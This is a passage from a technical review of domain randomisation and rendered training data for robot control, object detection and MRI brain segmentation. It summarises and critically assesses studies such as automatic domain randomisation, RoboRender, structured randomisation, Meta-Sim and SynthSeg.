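A real-world value outside its randomised range doesn't always cause a failure. When the simulated camera was fixed, it can't have matched the real one exactly, yet the error for a lone object rose only from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. Omitting distractors was far more harmful. The developer therefore has to know which conditions the robot will meet and which of them the network is sensitive to. Images drawn from the same incomplete ranges cannot reveal what is missing.

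### Ranges that widen automatically

Setting the randomisation ranges by hand takes repeated tests on the real robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI automated this in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Their robot hand relied on a vision model that used images from three cameras to estimate the cube's position, orientation and face angles. The model trained only on rendered images, which varied in lighting, camera position, materials, background and image noise.

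Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts the vision model with no variation and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick one property at random, and one end of its current range.
2. Render an image with that property set to that end and all the others drawn from their ranges.
3. Check whether the model's errors on the image are all below preset targets.
4. After enough such checks, calculate the share of images that passed. If it exceeds an upper threshold, move that end of the range outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

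Suppose the brightest lamp setting is 1.2, the step is 0.05 and the upper threshold is 80%. If the model succeeds on 90% of images at a brightness of 1.2, the brightest setting rises to 1.25. The model therefore trains on harder images only after it has learned the easier ones.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall width of the ranges by averaging the logarithms of their individual widths. This average rose from −0.565 at the narrowest stage in the table below to 0.806 at the widest, so a typical range became about four times as wide.

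| Randomisation | Orientation error, simulated images | Orientation error, real images | Position error, real images | Top-face angle error, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0° | 128.8° | 69.4 mm | 85.3° |
| Ranges set by hand | 6.5° | 7.8° | 6.5 mm | 15.9° |
| Automatic, narrow | 5.0° | 8.9° | 7.6 mm | 16.6° |
| Automatic, medium | 15.7° | 8.4° | 7.3 mm | 15.8° |
| Automatic, wide | 15.8° | 7.5° | 6.2 mm | 13.8° |

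Without randomisation, the model was very accurate in simulation but failed on real images. Its orientation error there was 128.8°, which is no better than guessing, since two random orientations differ by about 127° on average.

With roughly 75 hours of training for each method, widening the ranges automatically gave only slightly better accuracy than setting them by hand. Its main benefit is saving manual tuning. The results for the three automatic stages don't isolate the effect of wider ranges, because the stages with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

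Errors on simulated images would have been a bad guide for choosing among these models. The narrow automatic model's orientation error was a third of the wide model's in simulation but larger on real images. Akkaya and colleagues explain that the simulated images become harder as the randomisation ranges widen. A developer without labelled real images could easily have chosen the wrong model, as with the validators for adapted networks.

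The method also widens a range whenever the model performs well across it in simulation, without checking whether the real world varies in that way. A person still has to decide which properties the simulator can vary.

The vision model's remaining errors reduced the robot hand's performance. With the best control system, the hand completed an average of 26.8 of the 43 moves in a full solution when sensors inside the cube supplied the face angles, and 12.8 when the vision model supplied them. In ten attempts with each set-up, the hand finished the full sequence twice with the sensors and never with vision alone.

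### Camera position and table height

Most studies randomise everything at once, so they don't show which variations help. In March 2026, Jin and colleagues tested five factors separately with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. They started from OpenVLA-OFT, which contains a 7-billion-parameter language model, and trained it on 100 simulated demonstrations per task for each setting.

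Three of the factors change how the scene looks: the textures of the walls and table, the colour and position of the lighting, and the presence of distractors. The other two, camera position and table height, change the scene's geometry. The results table gives success rates on a real two-armed robot, with the average over the five tasks in the last column.

| Randomised in training | Click a bell | Place a cup | Hit a block with a hammer | Stack two bowls | Place two bottles | Average |
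|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 3.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.3% | 8.6% | 4.6% | 31.5% | 7.3% | 12.9% |
| Background | 11.5% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 40.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 23.5% | 17.5% | 4.6% | 42.3% | 16.2% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 36.9% | 24.8% | 6.5% | 49.6% | 15.4% | 26.6% |
| Height, camera and background | 47.7% | 33.5% | 8.5% | 60.0% | 21.2% | 34.2% |
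| All five | 49.7% | 41.0% | 11.5% | 63.1% | 23.8% | 37.8% |

Jin and colleagues suggest that changes in geometry strengthen the connection between what the camera records and how the robot moves. If the simulated table is always the same height, the network can learn the height at which to close the gripper as a constant. If the real table is 2 cm lower, the gripper then closes above the cup, even if the network has recognised the cup correctly. Varying the table's height in training forces the network to use the image, whereas changing the wallpaper does not affect the correct movement.

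The real tests varied the tablecloth, lighting, distractors, objects and object positions. The listed variations did not include camera position or table height, so randomising these during training probably helped by covering small mismatches between the simulated and real set-ups.

The results seem to conflict with those of Tobin and colleagues, who found textures essential and camera variation only modestly helpful. But they kept the table height fixed and did not pretrain many of their networks. A large pretrained model may already handle many textures and benefit more from varied geometry. Any ranking of these factors also depends on the ranges chosen, since a factor that varies only slightly in training can have little effect.

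How often the settings change also affects success. In the experiments above, they stayed the same throughout a demonstration. When Jin and colleagues changed the camera position at every simulation step instead, average success with that factor rose from 20.8% to 26.7%. Changing the background at every step raised it from 15.4% to 21.0%, while changing the lighting at every step added less than one percentage point.

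They also fine-tuned a slightly modified model with reinforcement learning, which trains it by trial and error in simulation. Even without randomisation, this raised the average real-world success rate from 5.6% to 33.4%. Randomising the simulated scenes during fine-tuning raised it to 42.8%. Much of the original policy's weakness therefore came from imitating a small set of demonstrations, and more varied images are only one way to address that.

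### A humanoid in reconstructed rooms

Lighting mattered far more than the camera in a June 2026 experiment with a humanoid robot. In *VLK*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned a laboratory and an apartment with a phone and built 3D copies of them. They generated walking and box-carrying movements inside these copies and rendered what a camera on the robot's head would record. They then trained a network to predict the next second of movement from the image, the instruction and the robot's current pose.

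| Randomised in training | Success in simulated walking tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Camera | 48% |
| Lighting | 87% |
| Camera and lighting | 90% |

Wang and colleagues ran these tests in simulation, using the copied laboratory with altered lighting and camera settings. The tests therefore measure how well the network handles the same two kinds of variation that the randomisation provides. They don't measure how much randomisation improves performance on the real robot, although Wang and colleagues draw a conclusion about real robots from them.

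The randomisation ranges may explain why the camera mattered so little. In training, the simulated camera moved by at most 2 cm, turned by at most 3° and changed its focal length by at most 2%. The lighting could come from any direction, and its strongest setting was almost four times its weakest. Jin and colleagues also measured success at precise hand movements, while a walking robot succeeded here if it stopped within half a metre of its target without hitting it, which makes a small camera error much less serious.

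Wang and colleagues tested only the fully randomised system on the real robot. It walked to the named object in 39 of 40 trials and picked up a box from the floor in 34 of 40, but picked one up from a table or similar surface in only 24 of 40. These trials took place in the scanned rooms with the furniture rearranged. The developers therefore had images of the target domain, and the results don't show how the robot would perform in an unfamiliar building.

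The real robot's camera images also became blurred when it bent down quickly, a variation that a simulator can easily leave out. The blur made the predictions worse, so Wang and colleagues added artificial blur to some training images and had the robot use the sharpest picture from the previous 0.3 seconds.

### Turning simulated runs into realistic video

More realistic rendering is another way to narrow the gap. Jin and colleagues found that adding ray tracing, which calculates how light travels through a scene, improved real success, while still higher quality added little. Huang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRender*, published in October, replace the renderer's final images with the output of a video generator. The method works in four steps:

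1. A scripted planner performs the task in simulation. The simulator records the robot's actions, an image of the robot alone and a depth video, in which each pixel gives a distance.
2. A language model writes descriptions of possible scenes, with different materials, lighting and backgrounds.
3. A video diffusion model combines the depth video, the robot images and a description into a realistic colour video. It generates all camera views together so that they agree, and makes long videos in chunks, starting each from the last frame of the one before.
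4. The robot's control network trains on the new videos with the original simulated actions as labels.

CyCADA's adversarial networks could add objects to a game frame that were missing from the frame's labels. RoboRender uses the depth video to keep every surface in place, so the recorded actions are more likely to still fit the new images. To add distractors, Huang and colleagues delete patches of the depth video and describe extra objects in the text. The generator then fills the gaps with those objects.

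The experiment compared three sets of training data on eight real tasks, with ten runs per task. All three sets started from simulations with varied object sizes, table heights, robot poses and external camera positions. The first used the plain renderings, the second added random object textures and lighting, and the third used the generated videos.

| Real task | Plain simulation | Random textures and lighting | RoboRender |
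|---|---|---|---|
| Four pick-and-place tasks with one robot, average | 20% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Open a fridge | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Open a drawer | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Pick up a radio with a mobile robot | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Place the green marker in a bowl | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Average over all eight tasks | 10% | 20% | 71% |

Part of RoboRender's lead over randomisation comes from clutter. Huang and colleagues put distractors on the real tables in the pick-and-place tests, but only the RoboRender training videos for those tasks contained any. Without distractors on the real tables, success on the four pick-and-place tasks was 48% with plain simulation, 70% with random textures and lighting, and 80% with RoboRender, so the lead shrinks from 35 points to 10. Tobin and colleagues had included distractors in training in 2017 and found them crucial on cluttered tables, so Huang and colleagues compared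 RoboRender with a weaker form of domain randomisation than the original.

The fridge and drawer tasks are better evidence that realistic video helps, because the tests added no table clutter to them. The robot had to find a handle that looked much like the door or drawer front around it, and it never succeeded when trained on either kind of ordinary rendering. Video quality also mattered. When Huang and colleagues generated the training videos with Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a general-purpose model, the robot opened the drawer in 30% of runs and never opened the fridge.

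Variety still mattered. With half of the simulated runs, average success on the two opening tasks rose from 0% with one video per run to 65% with two differently styled videos per run. RoboRender thus still randomises appearance, but it draws on what a video generator has learned about real scenes instead of arbitrary colours and patterns.

That knowledge comes from real images. Huang and colleagues adapted the generator on about 130,000 clips of real robots, so their method needs real data, unlike the networks Tobin and colleagues trained from scratch. The clips need not show the target robot or room, though. RoboRender reached 70% with each of the two test robots absent from the clips, the mobile one and the one that handled the marker. RoboRender changes only the images, so any errors in the simulator's physics remain. Huang and colleagues expect particular difficulty with soft objects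 that change shape.

### What too much randomisation costs

Wider ranges can help, but they also spread the training images more thinly. If a simulator draws ten properties evenly from their ranges, doubling every range makes images close to any particular real set-up 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times rarer. The network also has to learn a rule that works across a much larger space.

Akkaya and colleagues measured how randomisation affected training time for the network that controls the robot's fingers, using the simpler task of turning a block. Training took longer with wider fixed ranges. The network reached good performance faster with automatic widening than with any of the fixed ranges, because training began with easy conditions. The researchers suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough fixed ranges, the network would never learn. In their vision tests, however, the widest ranges gave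 the lowest errors on real images, so these results don't show where further widening would start to reduce accuracy.

A random camera position can also make the task impossible by leaving the target object out of the picture, just as cropping could cut out wheat heads. Jin and colleagues kept the table height and distractors fixed during each demonstration, even when they changed other settings at every step, because moving the table halfway through a grasp would disrupt the planned movement.

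Like random backgrounds, random colours can remove useful evidence. Tobin and colleagues' detectors learned to ignore colour, which was harmless for telling a cone from a cube. In Huang and colleagues' task, however, the robot had to choose the green marker from three that differed only in colour, so randomising the markers' colours would have removed the evidence it needed. A control network given depth images without colour succeeded in 30% of runs, about the rate expected by chance. Training with random textures and lighting produced no successes, but neither did training in plain simulation, so the loss of colour cannot fully explain the failure.

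## Object detectors trained on rendered images alone

Tobin and colleagues trained each of their detectors to locate one geometric object on a known table. A shop or warehouse needs a detector that finds dozens of products among clutter, draws a box around each and names it. In *An Annotation Saved is an Annotation Earned*, Hinterstoisser, Pauly and colleagues (2019) trained such a detector for 64 retail products using only rendered images. Its feature extractor was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, as in most of the studies below, so "rendered images alone" refers only to the detection training.

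### Three layers and a schedule

Hinterstoisser and colleagues scanned the products, and about 15,000 other objects such as toys and household items, to get textured 3D models. They built each training image from three layers:

1. **Background.** The software finds an empty part of the image and renders a random object there, in a random pose and with a random change of hue. It repeats this until objects cover every pixel. These objects are roughly 0.9 to 1.5 times the size of the average product.
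2. **Products.** The software places products at random positions. Up to half of a product may lie outside the image, and two products may overlap by up to 30%.
3. **Occluders.** Further random objects each hide 10% to 30% of a product.

The software then adds randomly placed lights with random colours and applies noise and blur to the whole image, so a product has the same image quality as its surroundings. In cut-and-paste training, by contrast, a detector can learn to look for the edges of pasted objects.

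The products' positions are random, but their poses and sizes follow a fixed schedule. Hinterstoisser and colleagues repeatedly divided the faces of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, to get viewpoints spread evenly around an object. The schedule starts with the largest size and goes through every rotation in the image plane for each viewpoint, showing all the products in one pose before moving to the next. It then repeats the poses at progressively smaller sizes, so the objects become harder to detect as training proceeds. With 42 viewpoints and 12 rotations, for example, the detector would see each product 504 times at every size.

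### Comparison with real training images

For comparison, Hinterstoisser and colleagues took 1,158 photographs for training and 250 for testing. The test photographs showed the products on shelves, in boxes or on random clutter. The photography took about 10 hours, and labelling the training set took 185. A second check took 6 more hours and corrected about 10% of the labels. Scanning the 64 products took about 5 hours. At the same speed, scanning the 15,000 background objects would take nearly 1,200 hours, but a developer can reuse those objects for other products.

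The experiment compared three detectors with the same architecture and starting weights. The first was trained on the rendered images and the second on the real photographs with data augmentation. The third used Hinterstoisser's earlier method, which placed rendered products on photographs and kept the pretrained features frozen. The first detector had the highest average precision and found the largest share of the products.

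This result applies to a fairly small real training set, in which each product appeared about 120 times. The training photographs showed products on cluttered backgrounds, and may not have included shelves and boxes like those in the test. Hinterstoisser and colleagues did not test how many photographs would be needed to match the rendered images.

### Which parts of the method helped

They also changed one part of the method at a time:

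- **Schedule.** The fixed schedule was clearly better than random poses. It both covers the poses evenly and moves from large to small objects, and the test does not separate these two effects.
- **Background objects.** Objects of similar size to the products, or larger, worked best. Small ones looked more like a texture, which made the products easier to pick out in training.
- **Products per image.** Accuracy rose with the maximum number of products allowed in one image.
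- **Background type.** Backgrounds made entirely of rendered objects were better than mostly photographic ones.
- **Image properties.** Blur and random light colours mattered most, and varying the camera's focal length mattered least.

The finding on background type is surprising because the test images were photographs. In both versions of the training images, products covered 20% of the image. In one version, a photograph filled another 70% and rendered objects filled 10%. In the other, rendered objects filled the remaining 80%. Hinterstoisser and colleagues argue that a detector can find the products by using differences between rendered and photographed pixels, which doesn't help in a real photograph. But the photographs may have contained less clutter of the right size, which would produce the same result.

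### Cars in unrealistic scenes

*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, by Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), compares randomised scenes with realistic ones as training data. The task was to detect cars in KITTI, a collection of street photographs taken from a moving car in and around Karlsruhe. The realistic training set, Virtual KITTI, is a computer-generated copy of five KITTI videos.

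To make the randomised images, Tremblay and colleagues placed 3D car models at random positions and angles in front of unrelated photographs, and covered the cars with random pictures. They also added random lights and "flying distractors", such as cones, spheres and trees, so the images look nothing like a street.

The table gives average precision (0 to 100, higher is better) on 500 KITTI photographs. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5.

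| Training images | SSD | R-FCN | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised scenes | 46.3 | 71.5 | 78.1 |
| Virtual KITTI | 36.1 | 64.6 | 79.7 |

Two detectors did better when trained on randomised scenes than on Virtual KITTI, while the third, which was the most accurate, did slightly worse. The comparison does not clearly show which kind of image is better, because the randomised set had 100,000 images and Virtual KITTI had 2,500. Tremblay and colleagues also stopped training when accuracy on the test photographs levelled off and reported only the best results, so all six scores are probably somewhat too high.

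With a smaller network, full randomisation scored 73.7. The score fell to 67.6 with fixed lights, to 69.0 without random textures, and by about one point without distractors. Freezing the pretrained features, as in Hinterstoisser's earlier method, lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 78.1 to 66.4.

After fine-tuning on 6,000 real KITTI photographs, the detector first trained on randomised scenes scored 98.5, and the one first trained on Virtual KITTI scored about 96.9. A detector trained only on the photographs scored about 96.4.

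### Keeping the cars on the road

The test of Tremblay and colleagues left out small and heavily cropped cars. A distant car may cover only a few pixels, and a detector can recognise it more easily if it knows that cars usually stand on roads. Scenes with cars floating at random angles cannot teach this. Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, therefore kept the layout of a street and randomised everything within it:

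1. Choose one of about 20 scenarios s, such as a rural road with two lanes.
2. Draw general settings g for it, including the curve of the road, the position of the sun, the camera angle and the maximum number of cars per lane.
3. Lay out the lanes, pavements and roadsides c as parallel curves with random surfaces, including cracks and oil spills.
4. Place the objects o along these curves. Cars go in lanes, facing along the road and keeping a minimum distance, while pedestrians go on pavements and buildings beside the road.

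The probability of a scene is then

p(s) p(g | s) ∏ p(c | g) ∏ p(o | c)

where the products run over all curves and all objects. The last factor is the important difference from ordinary domain randomisation, in which an object's position does not depend on the road.

The next table shows average precision on 7,500 KITTI photographs. A detection must have an overlap of at least 0.7 to count as correct, so the scores are lower than those of Tremblay and colleagues. The hard category includes all the cars in the easier categories, plus smaller and more hidden cars. The Sim 200k images come from the game Grand Theft Auto V.

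| Training images | Number | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI | 21,000 | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Sim 200k | 200,000 | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Ordinary randomisation | 25,000 | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Structured randomisation | 25,000 | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Using more ordinary randomised images did not make up for their lack of structure. On a subset of 1,500 photographs, a detector trained on 1,000 structured images scored 43.7 in the hard category, while one trained on 100,000 ordinary randomised images scored 25.6. However, the two methods differ in more than the positions of the cars. The structured scenes also had ordinary car paint and a fully modelled street, whereas the others had arbitrary pictures on the cars and flat photographs behind them.

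Variety still helped within the structure. Training on a single scene type gave scores in the hard category of 46.0 for rural, 47.7 for suburban and 51.9 for urban, compared with 52.5 for the full mixture. Removing random variation in colour saturation hurt performance more than any other change Prakash and colleagues tested.

On the same subset, a detector trained on the structured images also beat one trained on 70,000 real photographs from BDD100K, another driving dataset. The BDD100K detector scored 45.6 in the hard category. Real images are therefore not automatically better training data than rendered ones. But a detector trained on 6,000 photographs from KITTI itself, the target domain, scored 88.8, far above both.

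### Learning the scene settings

Someone still has to decide how far apart the cars should be and how high to put the camera. In *Meta-Sim*, Kar, Prakash and colleagues (2019) trained a network to adjust such settings. The network starts with scenes from a simplified version of the structured method. Each scene is a list of objects with properties such as position and angle, and the network changes the properties but keeps the same objects.

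Two signals guide the changes. The first measures how much the rendered images differ from unlabelled KITTI photographs in the features of a pretrained network. The renderer does not provide gradients, so the software changes each property slightly, renders the scene again and checks whether the difference has shrunk. The second measures how well a detector trained on the generated images performs on 100 labelled KITTI photographs. Adjustments that lead to a better detector become more likely.

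The results use an overlap of 0.5:

| Training | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 63.7 | 63.7 | 62.2 |
| Learned scenes | 66.7 | 66.3 | 66.2 |
| 100 photographs | 61.2 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Original scenes, then 100 photographs | 71.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Learned scenes, then 100 photographs | 72.4 | 73.9 | 73.9 |

Learning the settings added 3 to 4 points. Nearly all of this gain came from the unlabelled photographs, since the first signal alone gave 65.9, 66.3 and 66.0. Fine-tuning on the 100 labelled photographs helped much more. It added 8 to 10 points for detectors trained on the original scenes and reduced the advantage of the learned scenes to about 1 point. A developer with 100 labelled target images should therefore train on them first and improve the simulator afterwards.

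The adjusted scenes had more plausible distances between cars, but crowded scenes sometimes still contained cars that had collided. In several images the network moved one car exactly inside another so that only one was visible, which Kar and colleagues describe as cheating. The image looks more like a real street, but the scene is still physically impossible.

### Variety against realism

Tremblay and colleagues argued that unrealistic variation makes a detector focus on an object's essential features. A review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, likewise reports that in several studies, added variation helped more than visual realism. The structured street scenes seem to contradict this, since they are more realistic than ordinary randomised scenes and worked much better.

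Much of the disagreement disappears if realistic surfaces and realistic layouts are considered separately. Cars keep to roads in almost any city, so a detector can learn cues from a realistic layout that remain valid in the target domain. Products in a mixed box have no predictable layout, and Hinterstoisser and colleagues note that the structured method does not suit that task. Their own scenes are physically implausible, but they use accurate scanned surfaces for the products because the packaging identifies them.

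For industrial parts, where shape matters more, *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) reports that random materials worked better than textures chosen by hand. Adding more images made little difference by comparison. With random materials, the last increase in training set size, to 3,200 images, raised the score on real images only from 94.9 to 95.1.

*The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija, 2025) compared three sets of 500 rendered images, each with a different degree of realism, for training detectors of warehouse pallets. The realistic set showed a normal warehouse, the half-realistic set added stylised textures and coloured lights, and the random set included patterns such as animal fur and objects such as wheelchairs. Training on rendered images alone generally gave worse results than training on the 160 available photographs. When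 the sets were combined with photographs, the half-realistic set helped most on familiar pallets, while the random set helped most on pallets with new colours and positions.

This fits the idea that training on varied images helps a detector in unfamiliar conditions but makes it somewhat worse in familiar ones. The evidence is weak, though. Each of the two test sets had only 20 photographs, all from one site, and Bay and colleagues say that some differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. Rendered images of every kind helped when only 16 real photographs were available for training. Training on the rendered images first and the photographs second usually worked better than mixing them.

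Researchers do not yet know why a few photographs help so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that detectors trained on real and rendered images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. A few photographs might be enough to correct those layers. They may also stop the detector from relying on flaws that occur only in rendered images.

### Fruit and playing cards in 2026

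Hutter-Mironovova (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data*, trained a small detector, YOLOv8s, to find seven kinds of fruit. The rendered images came from Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, with random lighting, fruit positions, overlaps and small camera movements. There were two test sets of 100 photographs each, one showing plastic fruit on the background used in the real training photographs and the other showing real fruit on a new background. The table gives mean average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

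| Training images | Plastic fruit, familiar background | Real fruit, new background |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 97.8 | 74.8 |
| 100 real | 98.3 | 70.3 |
| 1,000 rendered | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| 5,000 rendered | 65.6 | 51.0 |
| 1,000 rendered and 50 real | 97.4 | 74.7 |
| 5,000 rendered and 50 real | 97.5 | 73.7 |
| 1,000 rendered and 100 real | 98.3 | 74.3 |
| 5,000 rendered and 100 real | 98.4 | 68.0 |

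These scores do not support Hutter-Mironovova's conclusion that rendered images can greatly reduce the need for real annotations, because 50 photographs alone did as well as the same 50 with 1,000 or 5,000 rendered images. Adding rendered images raised the score by more than a fraction of a point in only one case, with 100 photographs and 1,000 rendered images on the new background. There is only one score per setting, so even that 4-point gain could be chance. The paper also attributes the weak results to a lack of realism, but it did not test this, since all the rendered images were equally realistic. Its list of randomised properties does not include the fruit's surfaces or the background, which changed in the harder test.

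Rendered images worked much better for playing cards. In *Reading the Table*, Gäde, Kerzel and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid robot to follow Chef's Hat, a game with 18 card designs. They simulated games and collected 25,413 samples, with ordinary and randomised views of the game states. The randomised views varied the camera, lighting and surroundings, and slightly moved the playing field and card holders. The card designs stayed the same because the pictures identify the cards.

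One network located the cards and another outlined the zones of the playing field. The test used 100 real photographs taken by the robot, some in low or directional light. The best pair of networks reached an F1 score of 90.6% for assigning cards to zones and missed 1.5 cards per image on average. A pair trained only on ordinary views scored 62.7% and missed 7.0 cards. That pair used larger networks, but among card detectors of the same size, randomisation raised mean average precision from 51.4 to 84.5.

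Printed cards are flat, rigid and identical to their digital originals, whereas strawberries vary in appearance. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies, although Gäde and colleagues also randomised the surroundings much more widely.

### How far real test images guided the design

A detector can train without real images and still depend on them if its developers use real test results to improve the rendered ones. The studies differ considerably in this respect:

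| Study | Real images used in training | Influence of real test images |
|---|---|---|
| Hinterstoisser and colleagues | None | Apparently used to compare versions of the method |
| Tremblay and colleagues | None, or up to 6,000 for fine-tuning | Determined when training stopped |
| Prakash and colleagues | None in the main comparison | Used to compare versions of the method |
| Kar and colleagues | Unlabelled KITTI photographs and 100 labelled ones | None reported, as the 100 labelled photographs were separate |
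| Hutter-Mironovova | None, 50 or 100 | None, as the ranges were fixed in advance |
| Gäde and colleagues | None | Used to compare networks, with no reported effect on the rendered images |

Real test photographs influenced development most in a competition entry by Torquato Niño and Gardi (2025), *Synthetic-to-Real Object Detection using YOLOv11 and Domain Randomization Strategies*. They trained a detector for one soup can on up to 2,106 rendered images and no photographs. But they inspected its predictions on the 159 real test photographs, adjusted the augmentation and tried leaving out a group of rendered images that seemed to cause false alarms. They later labelled the test photographs themselves and used the resulting scores to choose which models to submit.

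They had good reason to look at real images, because the rendered ones could not be used to pick the best model. Their four best models all scored 99.5 on rendered validation images, but between 87.7 and 95.2 on the real photographs. The competition's official score for the best configuration was 91.0. That score is weak evidence of how well the detector would find the can in someone else's kitchen, because the test photographs had influenced the training set.

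## Brain scans: one segmentation model trained on randomised synthetic contrasts

In a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, the same tissue can be bright or dark depending on the scanner's settings. The scanner sends radio pulses that disturb hydrogen nuclei, then records the signal the nuclei emit as they settle. The nuclei settle at different speeds in different tissues, and the timing of the pulses determines which differences show up in the image. In a T1-weighted scan of an adult brain, white matter is bright, grey matter is darker and the fluid in and around the brain is nearly black. In a T2-weighted scan, the fluid is brightest and white matter is darker than grey matter. The review *Synthetic data in generalizable, learning-based neuroimaging* adds that contrast also depends heavily on the hardware, so even two T1-weighted scans of one person can look different.

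These differences cause trouble for segmentation networks, which researchers use to measure the volumes of structures such as the hippocampus. The usual accuracy measure is the Dice score. If X is the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that a network assigns to a structure and Y is the correct set, then

Dice = 2 |X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|)

Suppose a structure has 1,100 voxels, and a network marks 900 voxels, of which 800 are correct. The Dice score is 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.80. The intersection over union for the same result is 800 / 1,200 = 0.67, so Dice scores look higher than the intersection-over-union scores used for street scenes.

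In *A Learning Strategy for Contrast-agnostic MRI Segmentation*, Billot, Greve and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20 labelled T1-weighted scans. It scored a mean Dice of 0.89 on other scans from the same collection but only 0.59 on T1-weighted scans from elsewhere, and it could not segment other contrasts at all. An adaptation method could retrain the network for each new contrast, but a hospital archive contains many combinations of contrast, slice thickness and scanner.

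### How SynthSeg makes a training scan

Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, instead trained one network for all contrasts and resolutions, using the domain randomisation that had worked for robots. Their images come from label maps, which name the structure at every voxel of a brain. Each training step works as follows:

1. **Choose a map.** The software picks one of 1,020 label maps. Experts drew 20 of them by hand, and a program called FreeSurfer produced the rest. In half of the cases, the software removes the skull, eyes and skin, because some real scans lack them. It also adds labels for white matter lesions half of the time.
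2. **Deform it.** The software rotates the map by up to 20° around each axis, stretches or shrinks each dimension by up to 20%, shifts it by up to 30 mm and applies a smooth random warp.
3. **Draw the brightness.** For each label k, it draws a mean μ_k between 0 and 255 and a standard deviation σ_k between 0 and 35. Every voxel with that label then gets a random brightness from the normal distribution N(μ_k, σ_k²).
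4. **Add scanner effects.** Real scanners often make one part of the head brighter than another. To imitate this, the software multiplies the image by a smooth random field. It then changes the overall contrast at random.
5. **Lower the resolution.** Hospital scans often consist of thick slices several millimetres apart. The software picks a slice direction, a spacing of 1 to 9 mm and a slice thickness no larger than the spacing. It blurs and thins out the image accordingly, then resamples it to 1 mm.
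6. **Train.** The network receives the image and learns to recover the deformed label map at a resolution of 1 mm.

The network trains only on synthetic images, with one new image per step for 300,000 steps. Training takes about a week on one graphics processor.

### Three tissues and two random draws

A simplified brain has fluid in the middle, white matter around it and grey matter on the outside. Two training steps might give these tissues the following mean brightness:

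| Tissue | Position | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Centre | 30 | 170 |
| White matter | Middle layer | 180 | 105 |
| Grey matter | Outer layer | 110 | 220 |

The first draw resembles a T1-weighted scan. A network could segment it with a simple rule: below 70 is fluid, 70 to 145 is grey matter, and anything brighter is white matter. In the second draw, the same rule labels fluid and grey matter as white matter, and white matter as grey matter.

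No other fixed rule based on brightness would work either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a voxel of brightness b has label k is

p(k | b) = p(b | k) p(k) / Σ_j p(b | j) p(j)

Every label draws its mean and standard deviation from the same ranges, so over many images p(b | k) is the same for all labels and cancels out of Bayes' rule. This leaves only p(k), the share of voxels with that label, so the brightness of a single voxel provides no information about its tissue.

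The tissues are arranged the same way in both draws, so the network has to rely on shape, position and the edges between regions. It can still use brightness within a single scan. For example, once it has identified the central cavity by its shape, it can infer how bright fluid is in that scan and use that to find fluid elsewhere. Two tissues have about an 8% chance of getting mean brightnesses within 10 units of each other, in which case the edge between them can nearly disappear. The network then has to place the boundary using the surrounding anatomy.

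### Accuracy on real scans

Billot and colleagues tested SynthSeg on about 5,000 scans. In the table, DBS is a sequence used to plan deep brain stimulation, and FLAIR is a contrast that darkens fluid and makes many lesions stand out. The FLAIR scans had slices 5 mm apart, the computed tomography (CT) scans had slices 3 mm apart, and the other scans had 1 mm resolution.

The baselines for SynthSeg include a network trained on real T1-weighted scans, two adaptation methods (TTA and SIFA), and SAMSEG, a classical method. TTA adjusts a small part of a trained network to the target scans. SIFA translates images between the domains and aligns features, much as CyCADA does. SAMSEG estimates the brightness of each tissue separately for every scan, taking about 15 minutes per scan. The table gives mean Dice scores.

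| Test scans | Trained on real T1 | TTA | SIFA | SAMSEG | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, same collection as 20 of the training maps | 0.91 | – | – | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| T1, ageing and Alzheimer's study | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| T1, seven other collections | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| T1, 15 people | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| T1, 8 people | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
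| T2 | – | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| DBS | – | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Proton density | – | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| FLAIR | – | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| CT | – | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

SynthSeg scored at least as high as both adaptation methods on every set, even though they used unlabelled target scans and it did not. TTA almost matched SynthSeg on T1-weighted scans, but both adaptation methods scored much lower than SynthSeg on FLAIR and CT.

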